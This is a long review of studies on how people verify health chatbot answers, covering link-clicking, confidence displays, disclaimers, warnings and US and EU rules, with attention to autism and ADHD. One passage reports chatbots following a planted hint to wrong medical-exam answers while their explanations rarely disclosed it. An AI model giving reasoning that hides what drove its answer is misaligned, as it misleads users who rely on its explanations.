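In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, a Dutch team (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) recorded what people did when a chatbot's answers came with links to sources. They recruited 57 adults from the EU and the UK in July 2025, all of whom had used a chatbot before. Each participant went through a prepared conversation about coffee and heart health, in which a chatbot called Coda gave three answers, one of them containing a factual error. Every answer had two links, one to a page made to look like a scientific journal and one to a popular article, and the linked pages had the facts right. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions and earned a tiny bonus for each correct answer.

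In this experiment, 38 of the 57 people (two thirds) opened no links. The average was 3.6 page views per person, but this overstates how much most people checked. Four people viewed source pages more than 20 times each, accounting for at least two fifths of all views.

When participants explained their true-or-false answers, more than 100 explanations restated facts without naming a source. More than 40 cited the chatbot, and fewer than 20 mentioned a link. Some participants drew wrong conclusions from good information. One read that too much caffeine causes headaches and fatigue, decided that these symptoms could cause dizziness, and marked a false statement as true.

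Participants' comments help to explain the gap between surveys and behaviour. When asked about links, the largest group said they had used them in the past but not this time, and thirteen people said they never used them. The largest group may well have been telling the truth, since people had less at stake in an experiment about coffee than they would with their own symptoms, and some complained that switching between tabs was awkward. But anyone who has checked a chatbot's sources even once can truthfully tell a pollster that they check.

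#### A friendly chatbot and a scientific one

Degachi and colleagues also varied the chatbot's writing style. The "friendly" version used emojis and jokes, and said filtered coffee was "tastier too!" The "scientific" version called filtered coffee "less atherogenic", meaning less likely to clog the arteries. The researchers expected the scientific style to sound authoritative and so discourage people from checking.

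People returned to the source pages more often with the friendly version, but they did not open significantly more separate links. The effect also depended on health literacy, a person's ability to find, understand and use health information. Participants with high literacy behaved as predicted, while those with low literacy opened more links when the chatbot sounded scientific. Perhaps they were trying to understand the answer. If so, making answers easier to read could lead some people to check them less.

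These findings are tentative because the statistical model estimated 18 quantities from 57 people, only 17 of whom were in the low-literacy group, and a few very heavy users can change such results substantially. The two versions did not differ in the number of correct answers or in how often people agreed with the chatbot. The finding that most people opened nothing is much better supported than the explanation of who opened what.

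### Showing how sure the model is

A chatbot could help people who won't check everything by showing them which answers to check. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* with 404 people, who answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with wording such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right. Most of the gain seems to have come from rejecting wrong answers, though people still accepted some of them. The impersonal "It's not clear, but…" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

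Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked how detailed the signal should be. Their 192 participants, all graduates who had used language models and none in medical jobs, each faced eight hard medical questions. GPT-4o mini had answered them in advance, four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants could open the links in each answer or search Google in a panel beside it, and the software logged both. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four displays:

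- no indication of uncertainty
- one score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the argument, with a score for each step
- shading on individual words, darker where the model had been less sure of the word

| Display | Answers with a link opened | Answers followed by a web search | Agreed with the AI | Final answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56% | 34% | 67% | 66% |
| One score | No significant change | No significant change | 66% | 62% |
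| Score for each step | 32% | 25% | 67% | 65% |
| Shaded words | No significant change | No significant change | 73% | 65% |

The most carefully explained display, a diagram, led people to check less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated it as a substitute for outside evidence, and one participant said the AI had already summarised "all key information". Shading individual words was meant as a warning, but it made people agree with the AI more, perhaps because a mostly unshaded answer seemed to have been checked already.

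The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Elsewhere it gives link-opening rates for the step-by-step display of 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when the AI was wrong, which cannot average 32%. The direction of the effects is the same throughout, and is consistent with participants' reports of relying more on the AI.

Accuracy hardly changed. Participants did better than the 50% they would have scored by accepting all eight answers, but they still agreed with the wrong answers about half the time. People who saw the step-by-step display opened far fewer links and did about as well as everyone else, so the other groups' extra checking seems to have helped them little on these questions.

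That seems to conflict with earlier work that Degachi and colleagues cite, in which people who clicked on sources were more accurate and relied on the model more sensibly. People who choose to click may just be more careful. It also matters what they find in the sources and whether they can understand it.

The two experiments' very different clicking rates are not directly comparable, because the Dutch rate is a share of people and the American one is a share of answers. The American participants also had a search panel and had to report what they had checked after every question, which hardly any commercial chatbot asks of its users. Everyday checking is probably closer to the Dutch rate, and may be lower, because the Dutch participants had been told they would be tested.

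The displays also depend on the model being less confident when it is wrong. Language models tend to be overconfident, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not correct this. Scores might work better if they were well calibrated, so that answers marked 70% were right 70% of the time. The form of the signal may matter too, since Kim and colleagues' plain first-person wording raised accuracy and none of these three displays did.

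### Why people don't check

The first obstacle to checking an answer is a lack of knowledge. To test a claim about ADHD medicine, a user has to know which sources to trust, what to search for and how to interpret the results. One participant in the American experiment reported checking carefully through web searches and being very confident in the answers, but got only half of them right, no better than chance. Checking is hardest for people who know little about a subject, who also need it most. A bad search can mislead them further, much as a leading question to a chatbot can produce a bad answer.

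Comparing an answer with what one already believes is a poor way to check it, because it works only if the belief is right. One of the Dutch participants saw no reason to distrust Coda because its information matched what they already knew. But a father who has read that sugar causes ADHD will trust a chatbot that agrees with him more than one that corrects him.

People are also less likely to check a clear, well-organised answer, because it feels complete and they don't think to doubt it. Links can raise trust in a wrong answer even when readers don't open them and the linked pages would have revealed the error. Another Dutch participant was satisfied because the chatbot had "pasted source links", but admitted to not having checked them.

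Reading the chatbot's explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Afolabi and colleagues gave the same three chatbots 100 medical exam questions and added a hint pointing to an incorrect option. The models chose that option between 74% and 85% of the time. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's did in about half of cases. A user who read the explanation would usually have found a medical argument for the wrong answer and no sign that a hint had prompted it. The hints were blunter than what a patient would write ("The correct answer is option B"), but "my sister says it's just anxiety" is a similar but milder hint.

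The most ordinary obstacle to checking is lack of time. PBS published an account of an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot whether an ailment justifies time off for an appointment. Reading three guidelines to confirm the reply could use up the time she hoped to save. Several Dutch participants also felt that checking defeated the purpose. One said the whole reason for using a chatbot was "to get information in one place", and that they would use Google if they wanted to visit other pages.

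This is a reasonable attitude to most questions, such as whether to drink water with a cold. But the effort people will put into checking depends on how serious they think the question is, and they misjudge that with an early asthma attack or a sudden headache.

### Autistic people, people with ADHD and carers

There appears to be no published evidence on how often autistic people, people with ADHD or their carers check what a chatbot tells them. The polls did not report results for these groups, and neither experiment on links recorded whether participants were autistic or had ADHD.

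There are plausible guesses both for and against these groups checking answers often. Comparing several web pages takes sustained attention, which is hard for many people with ADHD, although someone absorbed in the subject may read for hours. An autistic user may check every detail, or may prefer one structured answer to several conflicting pages. Parents of a newly diagnosed child have a strong reason to check but often very little time. Researchers could settle some of this cheaply by repeating the Dutch experiment with these groups, replacing the question about coffee with one about autism or ADHD.

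Even a careful user would benefit less from checking answers about ADHD than about most other conditions. The experiments used factual questions that the right page could answer, but a page can't establish whether a particular person has ADHD.

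## Warnings and disclosure

Few people check a chatbot's answers without prompting, so a warning that companies build into the product seems an obvious remedy. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, reports that in January 2026 ChatGPT's standing warning read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information". The warning is the same whether a user asks about a cake recipe or chest pain.

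The model's answer can also include a warning, which may be a statement of the model's limits ("I am not a doctor") or advice to the reader ("See your GP this week"). Some researchers count only statements of limits as disclaimers, while others also count advice to see a doctor. As a result, one 2025 study found disclaimers in about 1% of current models' health answers, while another found disclaimers or referrals in nearly all of them.

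### The vanishing "I am not a doctor"

The 1% figure comes from Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They collected 500 health questions like those people type into search engines, with 100 on each of five topics (symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medicines, mental health, and test results). Between February and April 2025, they put each question three times to models released from 2022 onwards. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it stated explicitly that the model was not medically qualified, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count.

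| Year of release | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97% |

The yearly averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure describes a single model. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If that year's 7.5% is a simple average of the nine models, the other eight averaged about 1.3%, so most had nearly stopped giving disclaimers by then. A year later, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them in 2.1% of its answers, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

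Even the older models rarely warned users on topics where errors were most dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of those on medicines and their interactions.

Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not fit their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone gave disclaimers for 68.8% of the X-rays and about 26% of the other images. The average for the four 2025 models is about 10%, which is still a large fall from 2023.

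Nobody outside the companies knows why the disclaimers disappeared. Models that interpreted the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, so developers may have decided that better models needed fewer. But newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides accuracy, and developers may instead have removed the disclaimers because users found them tiresome.

The tests also went through the API, so people using the ChatGPT website would still have seen the warning it always displays. The warning inside the answer disappeared. Readers are more likely to see that one, and it stays with the text when someone copies it into a message to a relative.

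### Nearly every answer mentions a doctor

Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, used a much broader definition. The study took 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms. A physician and a psychologist rated 77 of them as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. In July 2025, four models answered every question, and GPT-4o graded the 908 answers on a five-step scale:

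1. no disclaimer or referral
2. a general disclaimer
3. advice to see a doctor if the problem persists or worsens
4. advice to see a doctor
5. advice to see a doctor urgently

About 97% of the answers included some form of advice to see a professional, and this advice was stronger for more urgent questions. The models differed mainly in how readily they recommended urgent care.

| Model | Answers advising a doctor's visit, urgent or not | Urgent referrals (out of 227 answers) | Urgent referrals for low-urgency questions |
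| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 87 | 9 |
| Grok 3 | 89% | 52 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 51 | 2 |

GPT-4o gave urgent referrals for at most 21 of the 40 high-urgency questions, so at least 19 people with potentially serious symptoms would have received weaker advice. An ordinary referral may have been enough for some of them, because the raters' top category included people who needed "timely" rather than urgent care. Claude, by contrast, gave more than twice as many urgent referrals as there were high-urgency questions. These results are approximate because GPT-4o graded the answers, including some of its own, and its agreement with two doctors ranged from moderate to substantial.

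Readers can learn little from a chatbot's suggestion to see a professional, because almost every answer includes one. Even if every answer without a referral had gone to a low-urgency question, about 90% of the low-urgency answers would still have mentioned seeing a professional. Advice to "go today" is more informative. A general referral is even less useful to an adult who suspects autism and faces a wait of years to see a professional.

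Newer chatbots behave in much the same way when they answer in text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested ten of them in November 2025, including ChatGPT 5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026). They found disclaimers, such as "please consult a professional doctor", in 82.8% of 250 answers about low back pain.

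When the same chatbots interpreted scans, the share of answers with a warning dropped to 28% of 50. Their text answers were 88.4% accurate but their scan readings were poor, so users got the fewest warnings when they needed them most. The exact percentage for scans means little, because the test used only five cases, which Zhang and colleagues chose to be hard. Still, someone who uploads a scan is right to be wary of an answer without a warning.

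### Google's warning behind a button

The AI Overviews in Google's search results have prompted a dispute over which kind of warning counts. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a reprint of a Guardian report from February 2026, reports that when users searched for health advice, the summary first appeared without a disclaimer. They saw one only if they clicked "Show more" and read to the end of the extra text, where it appeared in smaller, lighter type. It advised consulting a professional and added that "AI responses may include mistakes."

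Google did not deny any of this. A spokesperson said it was inaccurate to suggest that the summaries do not encourage people to seek medical advice, because they "frequently mention seeking medical attention" in the text itself when appropriate. Both accounts can be true, since the Guardian was describing a missing disclaimer and Google was describing advice within the summaries to seek care.

The weak point in Google's answer is the phrase "when appropriate". If a summary treats a serious symptom as trivial, it will probably also leave out the referral, because both errors come from the same misjudgement. A fixed warning at the top would appear whether or not the software detects the danger. Tom Bishop of Anthony Nolan, a British blood cancer charity, asked for such a warning, in the same size of type as the rest of the text.

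The Guardian had already examined the summaries themselves. Search Engine Journal reports that a manager at the mental health charity Mind described some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders as "very dangerous advice", and that one summary wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. Google disputed the examples and conclusions. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reports that Google then removed the summaries from some medical searches, but would not comment on individual removals. Removing a bad summary also protects people who would never have read a warning.

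Pat Pataranutaporn of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a researcher on the 2025 experiment on overtrust, told the Guardian that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust". Experiments only partly support that claim.

### A disclaimer that made no difference

In October 2023, Greussing and colleagues tested a disclaimer on 508 people in Germany. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a conversation between a user and a chatbot called ChatAI. Half of them first saw a notice saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

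The notice did not significantly affect how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem very slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's ratings were far more strongly associated with their existing views of chatbots.

Many participants may not have taken in the notice, since 55% failed a check on what they remembered about the chatbot's data sources, but the result was much the same among those who passed. The notice was also general, and few participants cared about the subject. The answer that followed the notice was factually correct, so readers who trusted it anyway were not making a mistake.

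### Five hundred people and four kinds of warning

A more elaborate warning did change people's minds in an experiment from November 2026 by Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. They registered their predictions before collecting data, recruited 540 US adults online and kept the 500 who passed an attention check. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five groups:

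- a baseline group, who saw only the standard line "AI can make mistakes" under a chat window
- general warnings about language models
- general warnings with an explanation of how the risks arise
- warnings about the use of language models for health
- health warnings with an explanation of how the risks arise

The four structured warnings came as a series of cards. Each card named and explained a risk, showed a short health conversation in which a chatbot made a mistake, and explained the mistake. In one, a user mentioned planning a family with a "partner", and the chatbot assumed that the partner was a husband. After a five-second wait, participants had to rate how important the card was and say whether they had already known about the risk. The two groups with explanations first saw other cards that described features of the technology, such as how a model generates text from probabilities.

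Everyone then clicked through the same five conversations, which were about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. ChatGPT had written the replies in January 2026, using GPT-5.2. Finally, participants rated how much they trusted chatbots for health information and how confident they were in deciding when to use one.

#### Lower trust, but no more confidence

On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.13 in the baseline group and 2.73 among people who saw any of the structured warnings, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (d = –0.45). If the ratings followed a bell curve, about two thirds of the people who saw a warning trusted chatbots less than the average person in the baseline group did. People who saw a warning also thought chatbots less competent and honest, and were less willing to share personal details or act on advice.

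Health-specific warnings lowered trust more than general ones (d = –0.26), even though every example in both sets was about health. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the warning has to be organised around what could go wrong for someone using the chatbot for health, and that adding a medical example to an abstract risk is not enough. Explaining how the risks arise had a smaller effect (d = –0.21), which was not statistically significant in the main test.

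The researchers had also predicted that warnings would make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence was lower among those who saw the cards (3.85) than in the baseline group (3.97), but the difference was not significant. Neither the health focus nor the explanations increased confidence.

Participants' comments suggest why. Many wrote that they would be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. One thought every example should simply have produced the warning "CONSULT A REAL DOCTOR". Another concluded that either chatbots were useless or people needed "a structured way of using" them, which the cards had not supplied.

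The examples could also mislead. One participant took a card about privacy to mean that a chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records. Others doubted the cards because the replies were much worse than any they had seen, and one attributed the difference to paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. As models improve, a warning that relies on obvious errors may become harder to believe, even if subtler errors remain.

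#### Who responded, and for what

Before seeing any warning, the participants who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident about when to use them. The warning cards lowered trust most in this group, bringing it closer to that of better-informed participants. After seeing the cards, people who knew more became more confident in their decisions, while those who preferred not to think hard became less confident.

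These findings are the least certain. The researchers measured AI knowledge with just two questions, and these three effects were the only significant ones among the ten they report testing. Under a standard correction for ten tests, only the link between AI knowledge and confidence would remain significant. A drop in confidence isn't necessarily harmful, since someone who was wrongly sure about when to trust a chatbot has arguably improved by becoming unsure. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's decisions were right.

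The warnings also worked better for some tasks than for others. Participants rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and ordinary web search for each of five purposes. The table shows how far the cards shifted their ratings away from the chatbot.

| Purpose | Shift in preference (d) | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help with living with a condition or impairment | –0.30 | Yes |
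| Medical questions | –0.29 | Yes |
| Therapeutic support | –0.25 | Narrowly not |
| Healthy living | –0.11 | No |
| Emotional companionship | –0.07 | No |

Companionship was the only purpose for which people preferred a chatbot to web search, with or without a warning. That makes sense, since a list of websites offers little companionship and the cards were largely about unreliable information. But some autistic people turn to chatbots because they are lonely, and a warning about factual errors will do little to protect them if a companion gives bad advice. The category at the top of the table, which includes tips and adjustments for daily life, is closest to the everyday questions that autistic people and those with ADHD ask. But its example was arthritis, and neither this study nor the German one looked at autistic people separately.

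#### Why the two experiments disagree

The German study was large enough to detect an effect the size of the American one, but its effect on trust was about 0.14 on the same scale, less than a third as large. Attention most likely explains the difference. German participants could skim past a single notice, whereas the Americans had to work through several cards, answer questions about them and write a comment. The Americans also filled in the rating scales soon afterwards, when some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

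No company requires its users to do anything like this before they ask a health question. Zhou and colleagues showed the cards only once, so the effect may also fade with daily use. Because even the baseline group saw "AI can make mistakes", their experiment can't show whether that line has any effect. The German study tested a longer notice than most chatbots display, and its result gives little reason to think the line works.

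### Labels and the advice itself

A more basic form of disclosure is to tell people that the advice comes from an AI. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg tested this in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* with 1,502 US adults in July 2025. Each participant read three pieces of health advice, all attributed to either a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

People rated the human nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, ChatGPT's 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13. The two AI ratings did not differ significantly, so claiming medical training did not measurably improve the AI nurse's credibility. Participants also considered the human nurse more competent. The sample excluded anyone who could not name the source, so the label probably has less effect on people who barely notice it.

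Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as who gave it. Expected advice scored 3.46 and surprising advice 3.12, although both were accurate. The gap was 0.20 points for a question about eggs and cholesterol but 0.48 for a higher-stakes question about chest pain. The surprising advice about chest pain was to treat it as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Landrum and colleagues found the same preference whether the adviser was human or AI.

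An AI label lowers the credibility of good and bad advice alike, and readers then judge the advice by whether it sounds right. That test is unreliable for autism and ADHD, where many false beliefs sound like common sense. For example, a parent may find it odd that doctors give a stimulant to a child who can't sit still, but stimulants are a standard treatment for ADHD.

AI labels can also make people learn less from good information. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues, December 2024) reports a study in which 1,500 US adults saw public health messages from the CDC's Instagram account. When a label attributed the messages to AI, people found them less credible and retained 17% less of the information, even though the messages were the agency's own and, as far as the researchers knew, not AI-generated. Hiding the use of AI was also risky, because participants who learned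 of it afterwards lost more trust in the agency. The study tested posters rather than conversations.

### What a warning can and cannot do

A warning that people have to read can lower excessive trust in chatbots, especially among those who know least about them, but a general warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Where a warning appears matters more than how strong it is, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong. If a general warning leads a user to ignore 20 answers at random, the user avoids about two wrong answers and loses about 18 right ones. If the warning instead appears on 20 particular answers, eight of them wrong, a user who ignores those 20 avoids eight wrong answers and loses 12 right ones.

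In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, hedged wording at the start of individual answers raised participants' accuracy. But hedging works only if the model's confidence is lower when its answers are wrong, which is often not the case.

The calculation also changes if a warning leads people to check an answer instead of ignoring it, because people who check a right answer lose only time. Reis cites a 2021 experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional, and other work in which disclaimers changed little. A warning that gives a next step ("ask your pharmacist whether these two medicines are safe together") would probably do more than one that only advises caution, though none of these studies compared the two.

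### The rules in force in December 2026

Much of the law that applies to health chatbots concerns what a product claims to be. In the United States, a 2016 statute removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, and in January 2026 the FDA reissued its guidance documents on two of them. These documents are not binding, but they show companies how the agency interprets the law.

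#### Wellness products

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), dated January 6, covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. The agency does not intend to check whether these products meet the requirements for medical devices. Some of the FDA's examples show that whether a product qualifies depends heavily on how its maker describes it.

| Counts as general wellness | Does not count |
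| --- | --- |
| Improving concentration, instruction following or multitasking | A computer game that will diagnose or treat autism |
| Tracking sleep, work and exercise, which may help in living well with anxiety | Helping to treat an anxiety disorder |
| Encouraging healthy eating | Treating an eating disorder |

Under the FDA's policy on wellness products, an app could apparently promise better concentration and fewer problems with multitasking, provided that it didn't claim to treat ADHD and posed little risk. A parent might well read such a promise as a claim about ADHD. The FDA states that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or that it works.

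The policy also limits warnings from wellness products. When a reading is out of range, a product can tell users that seeing a professional may help, but the notice must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. These limits stop a fitness tracker from acting as an unapproved diagnostic test, but they also push makers towards vague warnings, and the American experiment suggests that specific warnings have more effect.

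#### Decision support

The other document, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), concerns software that helps someone decide about care. The FDA issued it on January 6 and replaced it with a new version on January 29. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that this software is exempt from device rules only if it meets four criteria, one of which is that it supports a health professional. Software that gives the same recommendation to a patient does not qualify. The training provider CITI Program describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory".

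A general-purpose chatbot fits neither exemption well. It names diseases and discusses treatments, which takes it outside the wellness policy, and it talks to patients, which conflicts with the other exemption. But a product that misses both exemptions is not automatically a medical device, because the legal definition depends on whether it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Makers of general chatbots can argue that theirs are intended for everything from homework to travel plans. A notice that a chatbot is not for diagnosis may therefore help the company legally as well as protect the user.

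By contrast, the companies behind the authorised autism diagnosis aids declared a medical purpose and had to produce evidence for it. Sharma and colleagues cite research in which language models readily gave the kind of decision support that would normally come from a medical device. Users may therefore get a diagnosis-like answer from a product that has passed no medical review because its maker never claimed that it could diagnose.

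#### California and the European Union

California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits AI products from using words, letters or phrases, in their advertising or replies, that imply that their advice comes from a licensed human health professional. The state's licensing boards can act against companies that develop or deploy products that break this rule, and each prohibited use counts as a separate violation. The law still allows chatbots to answer health questions and does not require a disclaimer. Implying that a licensed human gave the advice would probably deceive people, since the human nurse was the only source that gained credibility from a title in the experiment by Landrum and colleagues.

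The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring disclosure. Under Article 50, which has applied to chatbots since August 2, 2026, providers must design systems that interact directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with an AI. This notice must be clear and given no later than the first interaction, so it cannot be placed behind a button. The rule has an exception for cases where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, which probably covers someone who has opened ChatGPT on purpose. It matters more for an assistant with a human name on a clinic's website. Article 50 does not require companies to disclose how often a chatbot's health answers are wrong.

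## How to check a chatbot's answer about a condition

People who ask a chatbot a question have to check the answer themselves. Health services, professional bodies and charities have published plenty of advice on how to do this. Most of it is sensible, but little of it comes with evidence.

### The published advice

The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation in the US, suggests five prompts, listed in full in O'Reilly's *5 prompts to help patients get the most out of AI chatbots*. A patient can ask for common causes of a symptom, a plain-language explanation, information that fits their situation, treatment options and their risks, and questions to take to the doctor. Australia's government-funded health service, healthdirect, suggests nearly the same five in *Using AI to better understand health information*. Both organisations tell people not to rely on AI for emergencies,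 diagnosis or treatment decisions.

The American Psychological Association accepts chatbots as a supplement to professional care but not as a replacement (*Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications*, 2025). Its 2026 guide also warns against using AI to interpret psychological assessments, according to eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*. A parent reading an autism report can fairly safely ask a chatbot what "adaptive functioning" means, but not whether the scores prove the clinician wrong.

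Organisations for autistic people and people with ADHD are keener on everyday uses. *Dos and Don'ts of AI*, from ASERT, a state-funded autism service in Pennsylvania, suggests using a chatbot to practise conversations and checking several sources for anything important. Meyer's *Can AI Chatbots Help You Manage ADHD?* (2025) recommends chatbots for breaking projects into steps but advises against using them for medical decisions.

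The advice conflicts in places. The AMA encourages patients to ask about the benefits and side effects of treatments, while Syracuse University's *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health* does not recommend AI for medication advice. The two conflict less if the AMA means learning about a medicine and Syracuse means deciding whether to take it. A paediatrician quoted in Cleveland Clinic's *Pediatrician Urges Caution When Using AI for Medical Advice* (2026) would limit chatbots to general matters, such as treating a cold.

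No published trial appears to have tested whether following any of these lists helps people make better decisions. Researchers have tested some of the individual steps, and a few of the results cast some doubt on the advice.

### What to tell the chatbot about oneself

Sources disagree most sharply about how much personal detail to give a chatbot. Robert Wachter, a medical technology expert at the University of California, San Francisco, recommends giving as much as possible (Perrone, 2026, *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot*). The American Medical Association's *What to know about AI in health* (2026) tells patients never to enter personal, private information. ASERT goes further and advises against sharing any health information, which would rule out most health questions.

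Wachter has the better evidence on accuracy. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 on medical cases, found that invented facts and gaps in knowledge each accounted for at most about 8% of the leading models' errors. Between 35% and 48% came from overlooking details about the patient or failing to connect them, and another 22% to 32% came from applying a guideline too broadly. A model also can't take into account a detail the user leaves out, such as a heart condition.

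A chatbot needs the clinical facts but rarely the patient's identity. A parent can write "My son is nine, takes methylphenidate, and has a heart murmur" and leave out his name, date of birth, school and health-service number, which add nothing to the answer. Anyone uploading a letter or an assessment report should remove these details first, including from the headers. Whether to mention an autism diagnosis is a separate decision, because the word alone can make everyday advice more cautious.

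The US medical privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, hospitals and insurers, but not to chatbot companies. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Associated Press that they keep health information separate from other data and don't train their models on it. The AP article was about the companies' dedicated health features, so the same promise may not cover an ordinary chat. Most chatbots have a setting that stops the company from training on conversations, but users have to find it.

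Settings don't remove every risk. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) reports that in 2025, people searching Google found private ChatGPT conversations whose owners had not realised they were public. The American Psychological Association advises users to share less data where they can and to ask for their data to be deleted. Parents have an extra reason for care because the history they type in belongs to their child, who may later object to its having been shared.

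### Asking a specific question, then asking it again

Asking a specific question is the easiest way to get a better answer, and it made a clear difference in the Romanian study of autism information. It also helps to describe the problem before naming a suspected cause. The Korea Daily's *AI Health Advice* (2026) advises against opening with "Could I possibly have a cerebral hemorrhage?" because it can steer the whole reply towards that illness.

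With one of the AMA prompts, the user asks for the common causes of a symptom and "what details would help narrow them down", so the chatbot can suggest what other information to give it. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Guidance and best practices for using AI* (2026) recommends following up on a reply that misses the point by explaining what was wrong with it. A good question makes errors less likely but doesn't show whether the answer contains any.

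One way to check a chatbot's answer is to ask the same question again in a new chat, with the memory feature off. In the old chat, the model also works from its first answer and tends to stay consistent with it. Newer models usually give the same answer again. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* reports that four models, tested on an inherited blood disorder, gave the same answer in a new session to 93% to 95% of questions with a single correct option. Most real health questions are more like the test's questions with several correct options, for which ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking gave the same answer 84% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 72%.

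If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong or incomplete. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, medical exam questions eight times each. It gave the same answer all eight times on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

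Larger models can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers to graduate-level science questions, each asked 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. That figure doesn't apply to everyday health questions, because the test questions are far harder than "What is ADHD?" and GPT-4.1 is an old model. But on health questions too, a model that has learned something false will repeat it as consistently as something true.

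A better way to ask again is to reverse the question. A father might ask in one chat whether stimulants slow children's growth, and in another whether it is true that they have no effect on growth. If the chatbot says yes both times, one answer must be wrong, and he can see that without knowing any medicine. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this idea to look for errors that two models had in common. When both models accepted a false statement, both also accepted its true opposite in 30% to 78% of cases, depending on the test. In the remaining cases, at least one model rejected the true statement, so reversing the question did not reveal a contradiction in both.

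The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, a 2026 press release about its user guide, recommends asking the chatbot to challenge the user's thinking. Wang and colleagues tried a stronger method, giving a model documents that argued against its unanimous answer and having it answer again. The model changed 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones.

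A change of answer is therefore a warning sign, but most of the wrong answers did not change. At the middle of those ranges, about 20 of the 100 wrong answers would change, and so would about 28 of the 646 right ones. Because there were many more right answers to begin with, a user who always adopted the new answer would lose slightly more right answers than they gained.

### Opening the link and finding the guideline

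Asking the chatbot again only shows whether its answers are consistent. Opening a link lets the user check the answer against an outside source, provided that they look for the particular claim and not just the topic. Searching the page for one distinctive word from the claim, such as "growth", usually takes a few seconds.

A familiar name beside an answer does not show that the answer is reliable. Parents have told Contact, a British charity for families of disabled children, that AI answers credited to it did not match its website (Contact, *AI doesn't understand families*, 2025). Cleveland Clinic warns that a cited source may be a forum where anyone can post. A link can also lead to a clinic that sells the treatment in question.

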